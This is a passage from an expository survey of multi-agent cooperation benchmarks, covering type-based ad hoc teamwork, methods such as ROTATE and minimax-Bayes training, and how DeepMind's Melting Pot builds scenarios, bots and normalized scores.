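Here π(b | H, θ) is the probability that type θ takes action b, and Q(a, b) is the immediate payoff plus the expected value of playing well afterwards. If the robot looks only one move ahead, Q is 1 when it and its partner choose the same side and 0 otherwise. After the partner has gone left twice, the predicted probability that it goes left again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The robot therefore goes left, which earns 0.84 on average, compared with 0.16 for going right.

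When the agent plans further ahead, it also accounts for what it would learn from the teammate's reactions. It may then accept a slightly lower payoff now to find out which type of teammate it has. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of players, actions and states, so practical systems examine only a sample of possible futures. Other systems prepare a separate policy for each teammate type or team and switch to the one that fits best.

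If the teammate keeps one type and that type has a positive prior probability, the agent's predictions eventually become as accurate as if it had known the type. Albrecht and colleagues tested the method in 78 two-player games with two actions per player, including games with conflicting interests. The agent had a list of ten types that always included the true one, and it often identified the right type within three to five rounds. The prior probabilities could still affect long-run payoffs, because they changed the agent's first moves, and an adaptive opponent's responses to those moves shaped the rest of the game.

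### When the true type is missing

The guarantee fails if the true type is not on the list. In an example by Albrecht and colleagues, a player alternates left, right, left, right. The agent considers only two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each type predicts about half the moves correctly, but the first move rules out the first type and the third move rules out the second. Both types now have probability zero, so Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero and gives no answer.

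If every listed type allows some randomness, the agent may instead become confident in a wrong type. Suppose the stranger in the corridor actually goes left 60 percent of the time, but the robot still considers only types A and B. After six moves left and four right, type B has a probability of about 0.77, mainly because four moves right would be very unlikely under type A. The robot now predicts a left move with probability 0.44, so it goes right. It will match the stranger 40 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if it always went left. Further observations tend to make the robot more confident in type B, even though that type is wrong.

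A teammate that switches between listed types causes similar trouble, because a single action can rule out the type it adopts next. Albrecht and colleagues also consider adding the action probabilities instead of multiplying them, which lets the agent track such changes. But this version can be wrong about a teammate that never changes. If the true type always takes one action and the alternative takes it half the time, the probability of the true type settles at two thirds, however long the game lasts. In the same paper, Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical test that an agent can run during play to check whether a hypothesised type fits the teammate's actions so far.

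*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) uses types to check a policy before it is deployed. The algorithm takes recorded play and picks the listed type that makes each teammate's actions most likely. It then estimates how each candidate policy would perform, and accepts only those that meet limits on unwanted behaviour, such as collisions, at a chosen confidence level. If no candidate passes, it returns "no solution". The calculation assumes that teammates would behave the same way whichever policy the agent used, which would be false if, for example, a teammate in a warehouse were a robot that brakes whenever the agent speeds up.

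Many recent methods replace the list of types with a neural network that summarises the teammate's behaviour as a set of numbers, which the policy receives as extra input. *JaxAHT* compared two such methods with a standard learner with no separate model of the teammate. In a foraging game, all three performed about the same. In a small version of Hanabi, both modelling methods did much worse than the standard learner. In Overcooked, where players have to divide up jobs such as carrying onions and delivering dishes, one of them did substantially better than the standard learner. The researchers suggest that a separate model helps when the best response depends strongly on the teammate's role, and that in other cases a standard learner with memory can learn what it needs without one.

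### Which teammates to train with

A learned model, like a list of types, may fail with teammates unlike those used in training. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes training with a diverse population of teammates as a dominant approach. As in zero-shot coordination, the designer usually fixes this population before training the agent. The agent may still do badly with competent strangers who behave very differently from those teammates.

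*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) creates new teammates throughout training that target the agent's current weaknesses. It measures a weakness by cooperative regret, the return that a best response would earn with a teammate minus the return that the agent earns with it. It alternates between training teammates to increase this regret and training the agent to reduce it. It also retains earlier teammates so that the agent keeps practising with them.

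Some regret is unavoidable. Suppose two agents each pick one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they pick different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second. An agent that can't tell beforehand which teammate it has can succeed half the time with each by choosing at random, but no policy always succeeds with both.

A program that looks only for large regret can also produce useless teammates. To prevent this, *ROTATE* counts a teammate as competent only if it reaches a minimum return with its own best response. Unlike the condition in the 2010 procedure, this one does not depend on whether any existing team would succeed with the teammate. The training objective rewards teammates for doing well with their best response, and a weight λ sets the size of this reward. For example, if the highest possible return is 100, the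 lowest that a teammate could force on the agent is 0, and λ = 3, then a teammate that fully maximises the objective must earn at least 75 with its best response.

A teammate could still cooperate in the situations that its best response leads to and ruin the game in all others, which would keep its competence score high while the agent failed. The algorithm therefore also checks the teammate's competence starting from situations that arise in training with the agent.

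In the original experiments, *ROTATE* significantly outperformed the methods it was compared with in Overcooked and the foraging game. The later *JaxAHT* comparison tried up to 140 settings for each method and task, with the amount of training fixed in advance, and found that no method was best on all five tasks. *ROTATE* was among the three strongest overall, but so was fictitious co-play, the older method that uses self-play agents and their earlier versions as partners. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled less carefully for computing power.

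### Training for the worst mix of partners

Designers also have to decide how often the agent meets each training partner. They usually choose partners with equal probability. If nine cooks in a training set readily make way and one never does, the agent can get a good average while learning little about the tenth. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train against the worst distribution instead. If U(π, σ) is the average return of the agents using policy π in a scenario σ, and β(σ) is the probability of that scenario, the aim is:

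max over π of min over β of Σ over σ of β(σ) U(π, σ)

A scenario specifies how many copies of the trained agent take part and who fills the other places. Training alternates between shifting β, the distribution over scenarios, towards those with low returns and improving the policy for the current β. The method is called minimax-Bayes because β serves as a prior belief about partners, chosen to be as unfavourable as possible.

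With this objective, training may concentrate on scenarios in which no agent can do well. A second version uses regret, which is zero in these scenarios because even the best response fails. But calculating regret requires an estimate of the best response for every scenario, which takes a lot of computation.

Villin and colleagues first tried both versions in a three-round prisoner's dilemma, although the players' interests in that game partly conflict. Each player's payoff per round was 4 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The training set contained nine strategies, including players that always defect. The version based on returns averaged at least 3 against every strategy, which is the total payoff from three rounds of mutual defection. Training with all scenarios equally likely gave a lower minimum of 2.00 but a higher average, 8.54 compared with 7.69. The version based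 on returns had trained so heavily against a constant defector that it had not learned how to play with a cooperative player.

The larger experiment used two kitchen layouts from Melting Pot. Two cooks with a limited view prepare tomato soup, and both receive 20 points for each delivery. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners with varied attitudes to risk and to other players' rewards. Self-play and fictitious play trained agents only with current or past versions of themselves. All the other methods could use the ten partners for up to 40 million steps of training. The researchers then tested the agents with ten new partners produced in the same way, and with Melting Pot's own test partners. The table gives the average return and the return in the worst scenario, over three training runs.

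| Training method | New partners: average | New partners: worst | Melting Pot: average | Melting Pot: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case returns | 195.7 | 66.0 | 273.8 | 224.9 |
| Worst-case regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 | 148.7 |
| All scenarios equally likely | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 | 106.3 |
| Fictitious play | 152.2 | 16.7 | 121.5 | 40.7 |
| Self-play | 117.4 | 6.7 | 101.2 | 29.0 |

Surprisingly, worst-case training did better on average as well as in the worst scenario. It also had the higher average with the training partners, 266.9 compared with 209.7 for training with equal probabilities. Equal-probability training is meant to maximize that average, so it would have scored at least as high if it had fully succeeded. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mix of partners in worst-case training worked as a curriculum and sped up learning. At least part of the advantage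 may therefore come from faster learning and might shrink with longer training.

The protection also weakened with unfamiliar partners. The worst return fell from 225.3 with the training partners to 66.0 with the new ones. The theory limits how much an agent can lose with partners similar to those it trained with, but that limit grows with the square of the game's length, so in a long game even a small difference between new and training partners can make the guarantee useless.

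### Several trained agents and changing teams

The 2010 procedure replaces one member of a team, but a company may send several robots to work with another company's machines. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) extended the problem to teams in which the designer controls N of the M agents. The environment draws a new team for each episode, varying the number of controlled agents and strangers. The problem reduces to ordinary ad hoc teamwork when N = 1 and to ordinary cooperative training when there are no strangers.

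A small game from the same paper shows why copying a good single agent may not be enough. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. The strangers choose 1 with probability 1/3.

- **One controlled agent:** If it chooses 0, the team wins when exactly one of the two strangers chooses 1, which has probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If it chooses 1, both strangers must choose 0, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Its choice makes no difference.
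- **Two copies of one policy:** If both choose independently with the same probabilities, the best they can do is to choose 1 with probability 1/3. The team again wins 4/9 of the time.
- **Two agents with different roles:** If one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the stranger chooses 0, which happens 2/3 of the time.

The designer can thus raise the chance of winning by coordinating the two controlled agents, without changing the stranger. The paper also introduced a learning method, POAM, in which each controlled agent uses its own observations to predict what all the others see and do. In tests on simple movement tasks and the combat game StarCraft II, POAM usually learned to work with its training teammates better than the alternatives did. Its predictions also helped it work with teammates it hadn't met.

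When several agents learn together, the algorithm has to estimate how much each contributed to the team's success. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that POAM gives each controlled agent its own estimate of future reward but doesn't ensure that the estimate reflects that agent's contribution. The paper's method instead divides credit using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that shares out the whole result and gives equal credit to agents whose contributions are interchangeable. This method generally outperformed POAM on the same families of tasks.

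*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops the approach further by splitting a team's value into internal cooperation, which is what the controlled agents achieve among themselves, and external teamwork, which is everything that involves strangers. Suppose a controlled robot can move three boxes alone, a stranger can move two, and together they move nine. Internal cooperation is then three boxes, and external teamwork is the other six, which are the stranger's two plus the four that neither could have moved without the other. The controlled robot's Shapley value is five boxes, its own three plus half of the joint four.

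Methods based on this split learned faster than the algorithms they extended, including POAM, and did better with unfamiliar kinds of teammates. Dropping the requirement that the credits add up to the whole result sometimes improved performance further. Each episode in these experiments starts with a new team, but the experiments don't test how an agent responds when a teammate leaves or a stranger joins partway through a task.

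## How Melting Pot measures social generalization

Stone and colleagues' procedure for ad hoc teamwork tests one newcomer at a time and scores it by the whole team's result, whereas DeepMind's test suite Melting Pot tests a population of trained agents and counts only the rewards those agents earn. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), who introduced the suite, distinguish two reasons why an agent may fail outside training. The physical surroundings may change, as when a self-driving car meets new weather, or the other individuals may behave differently. Melting Pot keeps the surroundings familiar and replaces some of the individuals.

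### From training to test

A *substrate* is the map, objects, rules and rewards of a game, without its players. Researchers can train agents on it for as long as they like, but the agents must learn the rules by playing, without a description. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) allows any training method as long as nobody trains on the test set. An algorithm may even use the other players' observations and rewards during training, although the finished agents must play without them.

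The trained agents form the *focal population*. The test adds a *background population* of bots that the developers trained in advance and the focal agents have never encountered. A *scenario* is a substrate in which focal agents fill some places and bots fill the rest. The test is zero-shot, so the focal agents' weights stay fixed. The bots come with the public software, so keeping them out of training depends on researchers' honesty.

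The main score is the *focal per-capita return*, the mean return of the focal players. For a scenario with N players, m of them focal, Leibo and colleagues define it as:

focal per-capita return = (1/m) Σ over i of cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

Here Rᵢ is player i's return, and cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player. The expectation E averages over episodes and over the policies sampled from the two populations.

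Suppose a scenario has five focal players, who earn 20, 30, 30, 30 and 40, and two background players, who earn 90 and 0. The score is the focal players' average, 150/5 = 30. The background players' earnings don't affect it, and neither does the way the focal players divide their 150 points. If one focal player got all 150 and the other four got nothing, the score would still be 30. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge this in their notes on an apple-harvesting game, where agents that learned to take turns would get no credit for sharing more equally.

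The developers left out the background players partly because they wanted one measure for every kind of game. The total reward of all players is always zero in a zero-sum game, so it can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one. For practical uses, they suggest also checking what happens to the background players. In the example, the two background players average 45. Their score is 0.5 on an equality index based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, where 1 would mean equal returns.

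### Resident, visitor and universalization modes

In *resident* mode, focal players outnumber the bots. These scenarios usually test whether the focal players keep cooperating with each other when a few outsiders are present. One scenario uses Clean Up, a game in which seven players eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Four focal players share the map with three bots that eat and never clean. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four should clean at the same time, so that more apples grow than the bots can eat before the cleaners get back.

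In *visitor* mode, the bots are in the majority, and the focal players often have to recognise and follow the local convention. Allelopathic Harvest, for example, is a planting game for sixteen players. Each colour of berry ripens faster as its share of the field grows, so everyone gains if one colour dominates. In one scenario, four focal players join twelve bots that plant green. The focal players get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, but they still do best to accept green, because planting red when so outnumbered only slows the ripening.

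*Universalization* mode has no bots. The program draws one policy from the focal population and fills every player slot with a copy of it, to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way. A policy that always leaves the cleaning to others would do badly, because none of its copies would clean either. Researchers could easily train for this situation, so Leibo and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic rather than a test of generalization. The mode belongs to the first version of the suite, and the protocol for version 2.0 defines only the resident and visitor modes.

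### One Clean Up scenario, step by step

In Clean Up, a player gets 1 point for each apple it eats. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate and slows apple growth, until at a certain level no apples grow. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river and earns nothing while cleaning, so each player benefits from a clean river but earns more if others clean it.

One resident scenario in version 2.0 puts six focal players with a single bot. The bot cleans whenever at least two other players are cleaning, and otherwise looks for apples. What happens next depends on how many focal players go to the river:

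- **None:** The bot doesn't clean either. Pollution passes the limit and the orchard stops producing.
- **One:** The bot still doesn't join in, and a single cleaner can't keep the apples growing quickly.
- **Two:** The bot joins them, so three players clean and four focal players eat.

Suppose in the last case the four eaters get 60 apples each and the two cleaners get none. The score is 240/6 = 40. The score would be the same if the six took turns and ended up with 40 apples each.

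Apples grow fastest with two cleaners, so a third isn't needed. Agapiou and colleagues expect the best results when one focal player stays in the river with the bot. But if the bot follows its rule strictly, it will leave once only one other player is cleaning. Leibo and colleagues had described this problem in the first version of the suite, in a scenario where the bot had the same threshold. If two focal players are cleaning with the bot and one returns to the orchard because three cleaners are too many, the bot stops too, leaving only one cleaner. Leibo and colleagues concluded that the focal players should accept having three cleaners.

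The best behaviour in the same game depends on the bots. When four bots clean all the time and hardly eat, the three focal players should only eat, because any effort they spend on cleaning lowers their score.

### Why a fixed division of labour scores badly

Seven agents that train together on Clean Up could learn permanent jobs, where two always clean and the other five always eat. Every training episode includes each agent once, so there are always two cleaners and the apples keep growing.

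The test breaks up this arrangement. The program fills each focal place with a separate random draw from the population, and the same agent can come up more than once. In the scenario with six focal players, each place therefore has a 2/7 chance of going to a cleaner:

| Focal cleaners in the episode | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| One | 32% |
| Two | 32% |
| Three or more | 23% |

In 45 percent of episodes, there are too few cleaners for the bot to join in. The agents learned nothing in training that would help them here, because eaters never had to notice that the river was dirty.

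Leibo and colleagues chose this rule to penalize fixed specialization. Agents can still divide the work, but they have to do so during the episode, by watching what the others are doing and taking on whatever is missing. In N-agent ad hoc teamwork, a designer can give the controlled agents different fixed roles, but a Melting Pot population can't rely on them because nobody knows which of its members will be present.

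Universalization can expose the same weakness more directly. In a chemistry game where players have to keep two cycles of reactions running, one of the algorithms tested in 2021 did well in self-play and with the bots, but badly when one policy controlled every player, because some of its agents had learned jobs that were useful only if others did the rest.

### How the developers build and check the bots

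Designing a new test for a single agent can take as much work as making a new computer game. In a game with several players, changing the co-players changes the task, so Leibo and colleagues use reinforcement learning to produce co-players for the test.

The developers started with a description of the behaviour they wanted from a bot and looked for a reward that would produce it. The software records events such as one player eating an apple or zapping another (zapping removes a player from the game for a while), and any of these events can serve as a reward or a penalty. To make peaceful but greedy harvesters, the developers let bots earn points from apples and penalized them for zapping. To get a less skilled partner for the cooking games, they used a copy of a skilled one saved earlier in its training.

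A single reward is often not enough to train conditional behaviour, such as that of the bot in Clean Up. For these cases, the developers train a "puppet", a network that can pursue several simple goals. During training, the goal switches at random intervals and the network earns rewards for following the current one. During play, a short hand-written program chooses the goal, for example to clean if enough others are cleaning. The bot's reciprocity therefore comes from this program, and only its skill at cleaning is learned.

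The bots also have to function among focal agents they have never encountered, so the developers train them alongside other bots that are likely to resemble focal agents. In a game based on rock, paper, scissors, the developers trained specialists in each of the three moves together with bots that received only the game's normal rewards. Finally, they test each candidate in 10 to 30 episodes with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bots, and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

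This process makes scenarios easy to add, and the developers know what each bot is supposed to do. But the background populations contain only the kinds of stranger that the developers thought of and managed to train. A good score is evidence that an agent can play well with those kinds of stranger, and only indirect evidence that it can play well with humans.

### How returns become scores between 0 and 1

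A return of 30 may be excellent in one scenario and poor in another. To compare scenarios, the developers rescale each return R:

score = (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest returns of any agent in the comparison. R_low should normally come from an agent that acts at random, and R_high from an exploiter, an agent trained directly on the test scenario, including its bots, for up to a billion steps. If the random agent earns 10, the exploiter 60 and the focal population 30, the score is (30 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.4.

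An exploiter sometimes fails despite its unfair advantage. In 16 scenarios of version 2.0, an exploiter did no better than random play, and the developers report a stronger replacement for five of them. Leibo and colleagues had given two explanations for such failures in 2021. First, strong bots leave a beginner with almost nothing to learn from, whereas opponents in self-play start weak and improve at the same pace as the learner. Second, in games that require cooperation, several exploiters that each pursue their own reward may ruin the result for one another.

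When the exploiter fails, the top of the scale is too low. If random play earns 10, the exploiter 11 and the best tested agent 15, that agent scores 1, even if a good player could have earned 100.

Scores can also mislead when random play, which sets the bottom of the scale, earns very little. In Coins, two players collect coins in two colours, one for each player. Any coin gives 1 point to the player who takes it, but taking a coin of the other player's colour also takes 2 points from that player. Random play ends far below zero. If random play earned −100 points and the exploiter earned 50, an agent that earned 0 would score 0.67. None of the standard algorithms that Agapiou and colleagues tested had learned to cooperate in this game, although their scores looked high.

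Random play can also score well. In a cooking scenario with a competent bot, the random agent beat all the others because it mostly stayed out of the bot's way.

Rankings of algorithms need the same caution. In 2021, a standard algorithm came last of three on average. In 2022, an upgraded version came first, probably because the developers had added a component that adjusts for the size of the rewards, but the scenarios had also changed. Training on shared rewards also helped in some games and not in others.

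### What the suite covers

The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Version 2.0 has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. A clear majority of these scenarios have mixed motives, and the rest include all the other payoff structures in this table.

| Kind of game | Example | How rewards work |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-motive | Clean Up | Each player keeps its own apples, but all depend on the same river |
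| Zero-sum | Running with Scissors | One player gains what the other loses, as in rock, paper, scissors |
| Pure coordination | Pure Coordination in the Matrix | Both players gain equally if they have collected the same colour |
| Common payoff | Collaborative Cooking | All cooks receive the reward for a delivered soup |
| Team competition | Capture the Flag | Teammates share a payoff and compete with another team |

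Many of the substrates turn a small payoff table into a game with movement. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When two players interact, the share of each token in a player's collection acts as the probability of that move. In the first version, mutual cooperation gave each player 3, mutual defection gave each 1, and a defector who met a cooperator got 4 while the cooperator got 0. A player with three "cooperate" tokens and one "defect" token who meets a pure defector receives ¾ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = 0.25, and the defector receives ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 1 = 3.25. Unlike in the one-step game, players may see what someone is collecting and can respond before they meet.

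Several scenarios explicitly test ad hoc teamwork. In one version of Capture the Flag, a single focal agent joins a team of bots against another team of bots. Hidden Agenda, a game in which one player is secretly an impostor, has a scenario where two focal crew members have to work with two unfamiliar ones.

In Commons Harvest: Partnership, whether a scenario tests cooperation with strangers depends on which players are bots. Apples grow in a room with two entrances, so two players have to guard it together, and both must leave enough apples for the patch to grow back. In one scenario, a single focal player joins six bots and has to rely on a stranger to guard the other entrance. Agapiou and colleagues class this as ad hoc teamwork. In another scenario, five focal players join two bots of the same kind, and both players who start in the room are focal. Those two may have trained together,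 so they can do well without being able to cooperate with strangers.

Version 2.0 also introduced roles, which let players in the same game have different abilities and information. In Daycare, a parent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs but can't tell which fruit the child likes. The child knows what it likes but can reach only the shrubs. If the child goes too long without eating, it throws a tantrum, and the parent earns nothing until the tantrum ends.

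To support roles, the developers replaced each fixed substrate with a *substrate factory*, a function that takes a list of roles and builds a game for those players. Researchers can train a separate set of policies for each role, and the test fills each player's place with a policy from the set for that role. Policies can therefore specialize by role, such as parent or child, but a designer can't add a "cleaner" role to Clean Up. Researchers can use the factory during training, but they don't know in advance which combination of roles the test will use.

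### How researchers use Melting Pot in 2025 and 2026

Scores from Melting Pot's two main versions are not comparable, even for substrates with the same name. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, a copy of the developers' release notes, records that version 2.0 replaced every substrate, bot and scenario. For example, the simplest reciprocating bot in the 2021 version of Clean Up needed one other cleaner before it would help, and its successor needs two. A release in June 2024 added scenarios from a 2023 contest, which drew 23 teams according to *Beyond the high score* (2025). One of those scenarios used the wrong bot and another duplicated an existing scenario. Version 2.4.0, the newest listed, corrected both errors.

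Some researchers still run the original kind of test. *Bidirectional Distillation* (2025), which proposes a way to train agents to cope with unfamiliar behaviour, reports normalized focal per-capita returns on held-out scenarios for five tasks, including cooperation, competition and social dilemmas.

Other studies use Melting Pot's games to measure something different. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains its agent on five substrates and tests it on a sixth. The agent therefore faces an unfamiliar game, which the original protocol was designed to avoid. Yang and colleagues, whose agent estimates where its hidden partner is, used a Melting Pot substrate as a third benchmark for zero-shot coordination, alongside their cooking games. Their method had the highest average score there too, but the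 agents shared a reward, so the result provides little evidence about conflicts of interest.

Some studies also use the games without unfamiliar co-players, so their results do not measure social generalization. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained small language models on Clean Up and Commons Harvest and gave all agents the team's reward. This turns two mixed-motive games into common-payoff games without changing the map or the apples. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses three substrates to check whether game characters controlled by one policy behave recognisably like the personalities assigned to them.

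The computing power needed for training is one obstacle to using the full suite. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) write that training on Melting Pot requires over 1,000 processors, unless researchers can wait a long time for results. They also point out that the code for the original baseline algorithms is not public. Their alternative, also called SocialJax, has nine games that run on graphics processors, mostly adapted from Melting Pot 2.0. A billion steps of Coins took under 3 hours in SocialJax, compared with about 150 hours in the faster of two Melting Pot set-ups on the same hardware.

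In SocialJax, Guo, Shi and colleagues report returns and count cooperative acts, such as cleaning a patch of river, rather than reproducing the test with held-out bots. They also draw Schelling diagrams, which plot the average reward for cooperating and for defecting against the number of co-players who cooperate. These diagrams can confirm that a game is a social dilemma, but they don't show how a trained agent would respond to a stranger, because their cooperators and defectors are fixed examples.

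Two other projects apply related ideas to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) adapts the approach to agents in structured social situations, and varies both the conditions and the behaviour of the agents' partners. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extends Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules that change between episodes. In its version of Clean Up, players must work out which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste, and there are 57,657,600 possible sets of rules. Each episode has five trials with the same rules, and the agents carry notes from one trial to the next.

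OpenSocialJax, which Leibo co-authored, therefore lacks the familiar surroundings that allowed Melting Pot to isolate social generalization. An agent may do badly because it can't cooperate or because it never worked out the tools. To help tell these failures apart, the researchers also track how many of the hidden rules each agent discovers.

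## Which abilities each test rewards

A test rewards an ability if agents that have it score higher than otherwise similar agents that lack it. Whether they do depends on the test's rules, and the three tests differ in five main ways. The table shows each test in its usual form.

| | Zero-shot coordination | Ad hoc teamwork | Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payoff counts | The single payoff that all players share | The team's result on the common task | The average reward of the focal players |
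| Where co-players come from | Separate training runs of the same method | A pool outside the designer's control | Bots that the developers trained, plus other members of the focal population |
| Unit under test | A learning method, through the agents it produces | One agent, or several in the N-agent version | A population of agents |
| What an agent can learn about co-players | Before play, that they learned by the same method; during play, whatever their moves reveal | Before play, often a list of possible types; during play, whatever their moves reveal | Before play, nothing about the bots; during play, whatever their moves reveal |
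| Whether co-players' losses lower the score | Always | If the loss hurts the common task | Only if focal players lose too |

### Abilities that pay when everyone shares the result

In zero-shot coordination, an agent's partner comes from a separate training run, so the agent does better if it avoids arbitrary conventions and makes a choice its partner would also reach, such as the one lever with a different payoff in Hu and colleagues' game. The agent has no reason to guard against its partner, because they share the same payoff.

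In ad hoc teamwork, the teammate may have an arbitrary habit that it will never change, so an agent can score higher by recognizing the habit. Suppose a teammate always chooses the same one of two sides, and the team scores 1 point whenever both choose the same side. Over ten meetings, an agent that guesses each time scores 5 on average. An agent that guesses once and then copies the teammate's first move averages 0.5 in the first meeting and scores 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9.5. In a single meeting both agents would average 0.5, so recognizing the habit helps only if the agent and its teammate meet again.

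Stone and colleagues' procedure removes a random member of the team, so it also rewards an agent for filling whichever role is missing. If a team needs a goalkeeper and two forwards, an agent that can only play forward will fit two times in three, while one that can play both positions and notices which is open will always fit.

Leading is worthwhile when teammates react to the newcomer. Mirsky and colleagues describe research in which teammates always play a best response and the newcomer steers them towards a better joint strategy. Suppose a pair scores 5 points when both choose A, 10 when both choose B and nothing when they differ, and the teammate always copies the newcomer's last move. If both are playing A and the newcomer switches to B, the team loses 5 points once and gains 5 in every later round, so it comes out ahead if at least two more rounds follow. Zero-shot coordination would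 give little reward for leading in this game, because a partner trained by the same competent method would probably choose B from the start.

### Abilities that pay when interests conflict

Melting Pot's cooking and coordination games reward many of the same abilities. Its mixed-motive games also reward other abilities, because a co-player may gain at the focal players' expense. The table shows what a focal player would earn over ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one bot, using the payoffs from Melting Pot's first version. In each round, players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. A reciprocator cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

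| Focal player's rule | Bot always cooperates | Bot reciprocates | Bot always defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Always defect | 40 | 13 | 10 | 21 |
| Reciprocate | 30 | 30 | 9 | 23 |

Conditional cooperation has the highest average. It earns the full benefit of cooperating with a reciprocator, and a constant defector can exploit it for only one round. But this ranking depends on which bots the developers choose. If half the bots always cooperated and the rest were split evenly between constant defectors and reciprocators, constant defection would average 25.75 and conditional cooperation 24.75.

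Real scenarios contain all these kinds of bot. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition and lists the 22 scenarios entrants could practise on. In some of the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, bots always cooperate or always defect. In others, they cooperate until someone has defected on them one, two or three times, and then defect in every later interaction. Because one defection can end cooperation for good, an agent gains by finding out how a co-player responds without provoking it.

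Understanding co-players' incentives can help an agent predict their behavior. In Clean Up, an agent that understands the rewards can expect others to leave the river when they think someone else will clean it. But the score is only indirect evidence of this understanding, because an agent can do equally well by learning the bots' patterns without understanding their incentives.

Visitor scenarios reward following local norms. In two of the practice scenarios for the planting game Allelopathic Harvest, focal players join bots that mostly plant green berries in one scenario and red berries in the other. An agent can fit in with both groups by looking at the field first, but not by always planting red.

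Testing a population also rewards behaviour that still works when many players adopt it. A lone visitor among bots that always clean does well by only eating apples, but not if most players do the same. The designer doesn't know how many focal players a scenario will contain, so the agents do best if they check whether enough others are cleaning.

### What the scores leave out

A good zero-shot coordination score is little evidence that an agent can handle clumsy or stubborn partners, and no evidence that it can resist exploitation or divide a gain with a partner. Ad hoc teamwork covers more kinds of partner, but the usual test has only one newcomer, so it doesn't show whether two newcomers from different designers would work well together. Ad hoc teamwork also leaves out teammates whose aims seriously conflict with the task.

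Melting Pot doesn't test whether separately trained focal populations are compatible, and its main score leaves out what happens to the bots.

None of the three scores directly measures willingness to benefit others. In a common-payoff game, an agent that cares only about its own reward and one that cares about everyone's have the same goal, so they can't be told apart by their choices. In mixed-motive games, willingness affects behaviour, but the score combines it with skill. A population may do badly in Clean Up because its agents can't clean efficiently or because each leaves the job to someone else.

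Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a formal way to separate the two. They distinguish capabilities, where having more never lowers the chance of success, from propensities, which are systematic tendencies that can be too weak or too strong for a task. For a tendency of strength θ, their basic formula for the chance of success is:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

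Here l and u are the lower and upper limits of the useful range, σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply success falls at the limits, and A scales the result. Without the upper limit, the formula becomes a standard model of capability. Generosity in the prisoner's dilemma would fit the full formula, since too little ruins cooperation with a reciprocator and too much gives a defector free points.

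Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested language models on colour preference, attitude to risk, sociability and the tendency to answer beyond their knowledge, but not on generosity. They used easy questions so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of skill. Capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a general set of propensities to make propensity profiles comparable across tasks.

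Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as an ability to achieve goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", and they measure social welfare by the total return of all players. But the 2023 contest scored agents by the focal players' average return, in scenarios where agents could promote social welfare while achieving their goals but did not have to. In the ten-round example, a focal player that defects against an unconditionally cooperative bot earns 40 and the bot earns 0. If the focal player cooperates, each earns 30. Defecting therefore gets the higher score, although it lowers the total return from 60 to 40.

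The bots' returns provide some evidence of how much agents benefit others. Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained on their own rewards with "prosocial" agents trained on everyone's rewards. In visitor scenarios, bots earned more on average alongside the prosocial agents. The main exceptions were cooking and chemistry, where the prosocial agents had not learned to do their part. Prosocial agents could also be easy to exploit. In two games that require coordination, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, two of the three prosocial algorithms did about as well in training as their self-interested versions, but scored closer to random play when they met defectors in the test.

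### Ability profiles from the 2023 contest

Trivedi and colleagues also tried to infer separate abilities from the contest scores. They used 16 tags to describe what each scenario demanded, and built profiles for eight submissions. The model behind the profiles used only four of these tags (resident, visitor, defence and flexibility), plus a label for each of the four games, which were Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, a prisoner's dilemma and Territory: Rooms, a game about claiming walls. Four of the eight "abilities" in each profile are therefore estimates of how well the submission handled a single game.

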